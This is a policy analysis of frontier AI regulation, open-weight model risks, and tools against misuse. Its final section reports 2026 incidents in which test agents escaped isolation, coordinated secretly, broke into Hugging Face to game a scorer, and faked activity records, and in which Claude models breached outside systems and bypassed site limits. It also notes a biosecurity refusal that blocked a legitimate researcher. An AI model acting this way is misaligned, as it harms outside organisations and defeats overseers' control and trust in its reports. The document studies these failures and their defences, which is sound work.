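In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Neither proposal became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and lawmakers then turned to disclosure rules.

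### What the law requires now

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
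| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Filing from 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Not in advance, but the European Commission can order a withdrawal |
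| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | None; developers may offer the government early access | No |

The state laws are deliberately similar. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks.

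A developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, which brings the idea of marginal risk into law. The other source can be a textbook, for example, but not an AI model like the developer's own, such as a rival's open-weight model.

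New York's filing rule most resembles a licence. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state has no power to reject a developer as unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a year of daily penalties is less than 0.1 percent of that revenue.

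A large developer that hides an incident or breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a developer in a hurry might choose to pay the fine. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, a penalty much harder to ignore. New York at least seems to be preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

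Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that this move from self-reporting to outside verification may be the next phase of AI regulation. The audit examines whether the developer follows its framework and has good internal controls, but it doesn't have to examine whether the framework is strict enough.

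The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary scheme for AI developers. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

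Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the review system it creates. In practice, developers have less freedom than "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export control to get Fable switched off. Developers now face something close to a release licence, though no statute sets out what they have to prove.

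### Bills that would require permission

Several bills in Congress would create such a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

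None of the three would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them and let the federal government block unsafe models.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. After that, developers would need approval to deploy advanced systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as requiring permits for development too. The agency's head would decide what counts as "advanced", could change the definition, and would have full access to developers' data centres. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

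*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It sets no test or numerical threshold, so a developer might learn only after training that it had built something illegal. Supporters may welcome that uncertainty because it would encourage developers to stop well short of the legal limit, but a prosecutor would still have to show where that limit was.

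Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will soon have a majority, but Wilkins is unsure whether the party's moderates will support the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

### Carelessness, secrecy and racing

Disclosure laws are most useful for making it risky for developers to hide information. They forbid developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a rule about releases can't cover a model that the developer keeps for itself.

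New York and Illinois count the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers that a foreign state has copied its best model may therefore not have to report this under that clause, even though a warning would be most useful then.

The laws do less about carelessness, because a developer can loosen its framework, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise on insiders just before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that makes a material change of this kind has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it could still release the model.

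Racing is harder still to address, because a developer that fears losing customers to a faster rival will keep hurrying even if both publish reports. Permission rules can help because they hold back every domestic competitor at once, so a company doesn't lose business to them by being careful. However, these rules don't hold back foreign competitors. Cappelletti notes that the prospect of China continuing while America slows down is one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions. Sanders answers that the two countries will have to negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

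### Foreign developers and criminals

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, which includes many developers abroad. But a state can collect a fine only from a company that has assets within the state's reach or customers it wants to keep. Alibaba does business in the United States, so it could lose assets or customers if it refused to pay. A Chinese start-up that posts its weights on a download site and sells nothing in America can ignore a fine.

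Licensing doesn't directly bind criminals and terrorists, who don't apply for permits and rarely need to train a model. Most harmful uses of AI take far less computing power than any of these laws' thresholds. Licensing can still affect them indirectly, because they use what developers release. If a regulator refuses to approve a dangerous model, criminals have to wait until somebody else publishes one as good. That wait could be as short as the five weeks between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and a refusal doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

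### Who counts as a frontier developer?

Most of these laws use training compute to decide who is covered, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs also need buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide, and a high threshold exempts the thousands of companies that train small models.

Regulators still have to rely on developers' reports of training compute because, as Ansari points out, neither the EU nor the United States can independently verify them. Outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute, as Anthropic's recent disclosure showed.

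A bigger problem is that a leading model can fall below the threshold. If the training figures Anthropic disclosed include fine-tuning, as the legal definition does, then most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a less willing developer using the same methods wouldn't have to.

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more compute each year, so the law covers more models. And if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. That would reduce paperwork, but it would end the presumption of systemic risk for most of this year's Claude models.

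Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Ansari summarises four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a small trained model into a larger one
- using more computing power when the model runs

The New York and Illinois laws add the compute for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one big project into two small ones. The laws are less effective when the original model belongs to somebody else. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations. A company that downloads a huge model and uses 10^19 operations to remove its safeguards is therefore not a frontier developer.

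**Distillation.** An early version of the RAISE bill in the New York State Senate also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Before its amendment, the Act applied to distillation that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to Alston & Bird. The amended Act has no such clause. Even the $5 million threshold would have missed a lot of distillation, since training a mid-sized model on all the exchanges that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude would cost roughly $150,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

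**Inference.** Ansari suggests that a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers once. None of the thresholds includes that extra computation. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. An eight-chip server could do this in about 17 minutes at 10^14 operations a second per chip. A company that answered a million questions a day this way would need more than 90,000 chips.

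Extra inference is therefore expensive for a business, but someone who needs only one good answer can afford it. It helps most where a computer can check which attempt worked, as with many hacking tasks, and less in laboratory biology, where checking each attempt could take weeks.

Sara Hooker, whom Ansari also discusses, concludes from such methods that compute thresholds are short-sighted, because the link between training compute and risk is not stable. Pistillo and colleagues defend the thresholds as a first filter, before tests of what the model can do and monitoring after release. Their view is more convincing for permission to train, when a regulator has little other evidence. A regulator deciding whether to permit release can test the model directly, because it already exists.

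The June order takes that approach by testing models for hacking ability. Such a test can catch a model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But it covers only hacking, and it depends on the testers finding the best way to draw out a model's abilities. The EU combines the two approaches by also letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model as capable as those above that threshold.

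Company size is much easier to measure. The $500 million revenue test spares small developers from the most demanding duties, and it counts affiliates, so a large company can't escape by training its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below the threshold. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might be necessary if they do.

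### Rules for running models and renting chips

Governments could instead regulate the companies that run models. Those companies might have to keep records of use, prove which model they are serving or block certain requests. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use. A second reviewer rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

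The high readiness applies mainly to honest companies serving users of low or medium skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, though controls in the surrounding platform may survive. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a developer about a training run.

Customer checks target people who rent chips instead of buying them. The 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, but a cluster of 29,000, well below the threshold, can finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

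Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. The companies would not need to look at the customer's data or code. A 10^26 FLOP run would stand out because it takes about 70 million chip-hours, whereas fine-tuning a mid-sized model takes about six chip-hours.

Software can also help identify what a customer is doing. In one set of experiments, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

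A determined customer can also split the work among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the total. This is awkward for a training run but easy for a fleet of separate agents. Customer checks therefore work best against large, covert training projects. For a criminal renting one server, an identity check is a nuisance, and forged documents can often get around it. The check does leave police a name and a payment to trace, which requiring permission to train would not.

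### Do licences protect the big companies?

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal led some people to suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Any rule with fixed costs is easier for a large company to bear. The state laws largely avoid this problem. Small developers are exempt from most of the duties, large ones pay the regulators' costs in New York and Illinois, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Writing a framework is a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

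Requiring permission can favor incumbents. A company with ten products can wait six months for approval of the eleventh, while a start-up may run out of money. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill might favor incumbents even more if they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers were unable to build any. Giving incumbents this advantage may be justified to control models that could help kill thousands of people, but it is a good reason to require permission for very few models.

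### Can approval create false confidence?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Anthropic's efficient models have strengthened that argument.

Regulators can also misjudge the models they do review. The government reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, then had it switched off within days because of Amazon's findings. Whichever decision was right, the test had not settled whether the model should be available.

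A regulator doesn't have to get everything right in advance for a hosted model, because it can keep watching the model and withdraw its approval. This doesn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

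## What still works once a dangerous model can be downloaded?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the most useful defences are outside the model. Software companies can repair flaws faster, DNA suppliers can check orders and banks can check payments. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a skilled person with the right data can undo that with less than $100 of computing. Safeguards on hosted models mostly delay attackers, by about four to seven months for hacking.

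### What publication changes

Once weights are public, the developer can't recall them or monitor their use, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Anyone who does this can post the altered copy, so a novice may need no technical skill.

Some open models refuse little even before anyone alters them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

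### How long is the delay?

Testers measure the delay by giving an open model the same tasks as older closed models, finding the closed model it matches, and counting the months between the two release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the long attack. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025.

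Epoch AI has made similar estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the newer GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for other abilities.

| Ability | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
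| Long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

None of these estimates covers weapons biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

The delay may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not.

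Models with similar general ability can also differ widely in hacking ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on an index of general ability. But The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers gave models 41 exploit-building tasks, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20, while K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none.

Safeguards around a hosted model protect a dangerous ability only until attackers find a bypass or an equally able open model appears, whichever comes first. Once the open model is available, the safeguards stop only people who don't switch to it. They remain useful because each new hosted model has abilities that open models lack, but the abilities they protect keep changing.

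Attackers may switch to open models even if nothing blocks them from using closed ones, because open models are cheaper. AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Honest users also switch to open models when a closed model refuses. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models about a method of preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four open models answered, and an expert rated two of their answers above the one from the older Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience a researcher without keeping information from an attacker.

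### What attackers use

Attackers already combine open models with automated hacking tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software that security professionals built to test their own defences, and connect it to cheap open models or, through illegal resellers, to hosted models. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

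According to the NCSC, the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and the tools give them no new abilities. The tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are easy to detect, at least for now. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That is encouraging, but the NCSC mainly sees attacks that victims notice and report, so it probably undercounts stealthy ones. It also didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. This matters for policy because a developer can close a reseller's accounts but can do nothing about a downloaded model.

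### Who the remaining measures reach

| Measure | Reaches | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Novices, and groups without specialists | Experts, states, and anyone who finds a retrained copy |
| Testing before release | Developers willing to hold a model back | Developers that publish anyway |
| Faster patching | Anyone who relies on known flaws | Attackers with a secret flaw; victims who can't update |
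| DNA screening | Anyone who has to buy DNA | States; customers of sellers that don't check |
| Fraud checks | Criminals who need a payment | Propagandists and harassers |

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't repeat what it never learned, so a developer can remove dangerous documents before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the data, while others saw filtered versions. The full filter has three steps:

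1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model drew up from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons.
2. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90 percent of documents passed at this point.
3. A small classifier examines the rest and decides which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The full filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

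O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on one version of the test. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered one.

Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred. Further training on harmless text also undid one of those methods but didn't affect the filtered models.

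A filtered model can still use the missing information if a user pastes in a passage containing it. A second method, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped against this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. That is a fair point about simple facts, though a model might still help a novice apply them.

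Resisting 10,000 steps of training may not be enough, since O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, because the datasets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing if a suitable dataset already existed. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the attacker has the data and knows how to use it.

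Maiwald and colleagues also studied filtering in specialised biology models, training protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some of them on data without any viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

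Filtering training data probably suits chatbots better than protein models. For chatbots, it mainly needs to stop novices, who are unlikely to have the missing data or know how to retrain a model. Protein models mainly help trained biologists, who are much more likely to have the data and the skills. In either case, one expert can share a retrained copy with everyone else.

Later research has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous lines. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters medical text from the training data and also regularly adjusts the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. After both steps, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an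 unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If this also works for larger models and for weapons biology, the extra computing needed to undo the protection would still be cheap, but finding 20 times as much relevant data could be a serious obstacle.

Filtering training data is less promising for other dangers. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking draws on ordinary programming knowledge, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably ruin the model's programming ability.

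### Testing before release

Any decision to hold a model back has to come before its weights are public. Moonshot put a hosted version of K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

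Moonshot published the weights anyway. The test gave defenders a few days' warning, but neither institute could stop a Chinese company from publishing.

CFG's *Beyond the binary* (2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. It notes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 over safety concerns, but it did so voluntarily and under its own rules. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review scheme excludes open models. That is hard to justify, because a mistaken release of an open model cannot be undone.

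Testers should also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and then measure what it can do, since attackers will remove them too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Patching, DNA orders and payments

**Patching.** Attackers can't use a repaired flaw, whichever model they have. But a published repair shows where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and users need to install it quickly.

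Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The UK government held weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search its public code for vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in the same article that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

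**DNA screening.** Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, has staff review any matches and checks who the customer is. Screening can stop a buyer even if an open model gave them perfect instructions. It does little against a state that can make its own DNA.

Screening of DNA orders has had serious gaps. In an experiment that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Many suppliers screen voluntarily, but a buyer can avoid screening by finding one supplier that doesn't.

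**Fraud checks.** Before changing a supplier's bank details, a company can phone the supplier on a number it already has. This works equally well against emails written by a person, a hosted model or an open one. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, so they have a strong reason to question suspicious transfers. These measures don't stop political botnets or people making fake sexual images, because neither relies on a payment from the victim.

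### Adapt or prevent?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should focus on preparing for dangerous abilities to spread. Any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so preventing its spread would eventually require intrusive controls on huge numbers of people and ordinary computers. But at first, usually only a few well-funded developers have a new ability. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences.

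In its latest warning, on 1 December 2026, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they could have similar abilities by mid-2027. A well-run company can follow this advice in that time, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update probably can't.

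Whether adaptation is enough depends on how long the defence takes compared with the delay. A software company can send the same fix to millions of machines in a day. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and an attacker might be able to alter the virus to make the vaccine less effective. If an adequate defence against engineered viruses takes ten years, a delay of seven months helps very little. Some attacks may never have an adequate, affordable defence.

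Some biological defences still work because they protect against many diseases, including ones that nobody has seen before. Governments can use protective masks, cleaner indoor air and sewage monitoring without knowing which virus an attacker will choose. These defences take years to put in place, so governments would have to start well before an AI model posed the threat.

Toner's argument is therefore much stronger for hacking and fraud than for biology. Attackers may keep the advantage in biology, so developers have good reason to filter training data and withhold model weights, even if that only delays the danger.

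### The case for publishing

Open models also help defenders. AISI notes that organisations can rely on these models not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In a Next Web article, the site's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

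Both claims are plausible, and the balance depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model helps defenders most when they can act on what it finds. A software company can fix a flaw that a model finds in its code, but a hospital can't do much with a model that designs viruses.

The case for publishing is also stronger when an equally capable model is already available, because one more adds little risk. Likewise, one country's restrictions achieve little if companies elsewhere publish. The best open models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing dangerous weights would delay attackers only if an American company would have published first.

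Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish model weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips. American chip controls may make Chinese companies more likely to publish by limiting how many customers they can serve themselves. An agreement with China on which models to hold back could do more than any American rule to lengthen the delay before dangerous models can be downloaded. However, China's draft export controls exempt models that are already public.

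## Which tools reach an AI system that acts on its own, or the developer that runs it?

Most AI governance tools keep something away from outsiders, such as smugglers, thieves or criminals with chatbot accounts. They do much less when the danger starts inside the company that built the model. In 2026, AI systems attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to, and none of the five main tools, as governments and companies then used them, hindered the attacks. Better isolation of the test systems, live blocking of dangerous actions and a quicker response to early warnings probably would have hindered them.

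### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran the tests without the safeguards that protect its public products so it could measure the models' full ability. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed.

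*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But some agents, whose tasks were impossible by mistake, started looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

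Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained the wrong way. They probably broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained.

Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small tests aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

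OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs started leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a similar message board, but the on-call team said the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

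### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic has reported four similar incidents, all in hacking tests that an outside partner built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

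In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases milder than the break-ins, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but the cases occurred in ordinary internal use as well as in tests. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The disclosure also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

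The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, had the same problem when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

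### What the tools could have done

| Tool | Prevent the incidents? | Limit them? | Reveal them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No | No | No |
| On-chip mechanisms | No | Only if someone ordered a stop | No; the work would look normal |
| Weight security | No | Could keep agents away from the weights | Perhaps, through traffic monitoring |
| Developer licensing | Only if it set rules for internal tests | Only if a regulator could halt a test | Yes, through reporting duties |
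| Refusal training | Little | Little | No |
| Live blocking of agents' actions | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Export controls don't reach OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies buy their chips domestically. Rules aimed at large clusters wouldn't apply either, because the amount of computing was small. By the estimates used earlier for fleets of agents, 1,200 agents need between 50 and 540 H100s.

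Requiring a licence to release a model would not have helped either. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release.

### Refusing a request and behaving safely

Training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it to judge what a person asks for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a legitimate instruction, to attack a test program, and the harm came from how they carried it out. A model that refused all hacking would not have attacked Hugging Face, but it would also have failed the test and been useless to security staff who need such work done.

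Safe behaviour requires other habits: staying within the scope of a task, checking whether a target is part of the exercise, and giving up when the only way to succeed is to cheat. Developers can train for these too, with partial success so far. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so the figure is hard to interpret, but 30 percent would be far too high for a system that works unsupervised.

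Some other safeguards around a hosted model do monitor actions. Anthropic found afterwards that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. Both companies had turned such safeguards off for testing. This is a sensible way to measure a model's abilities, but a new model then has the fewest restrictions at the stage when its developer knows the least about it.

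A developer can avoid this by blocking attempts to leave the test instead of blocking all hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

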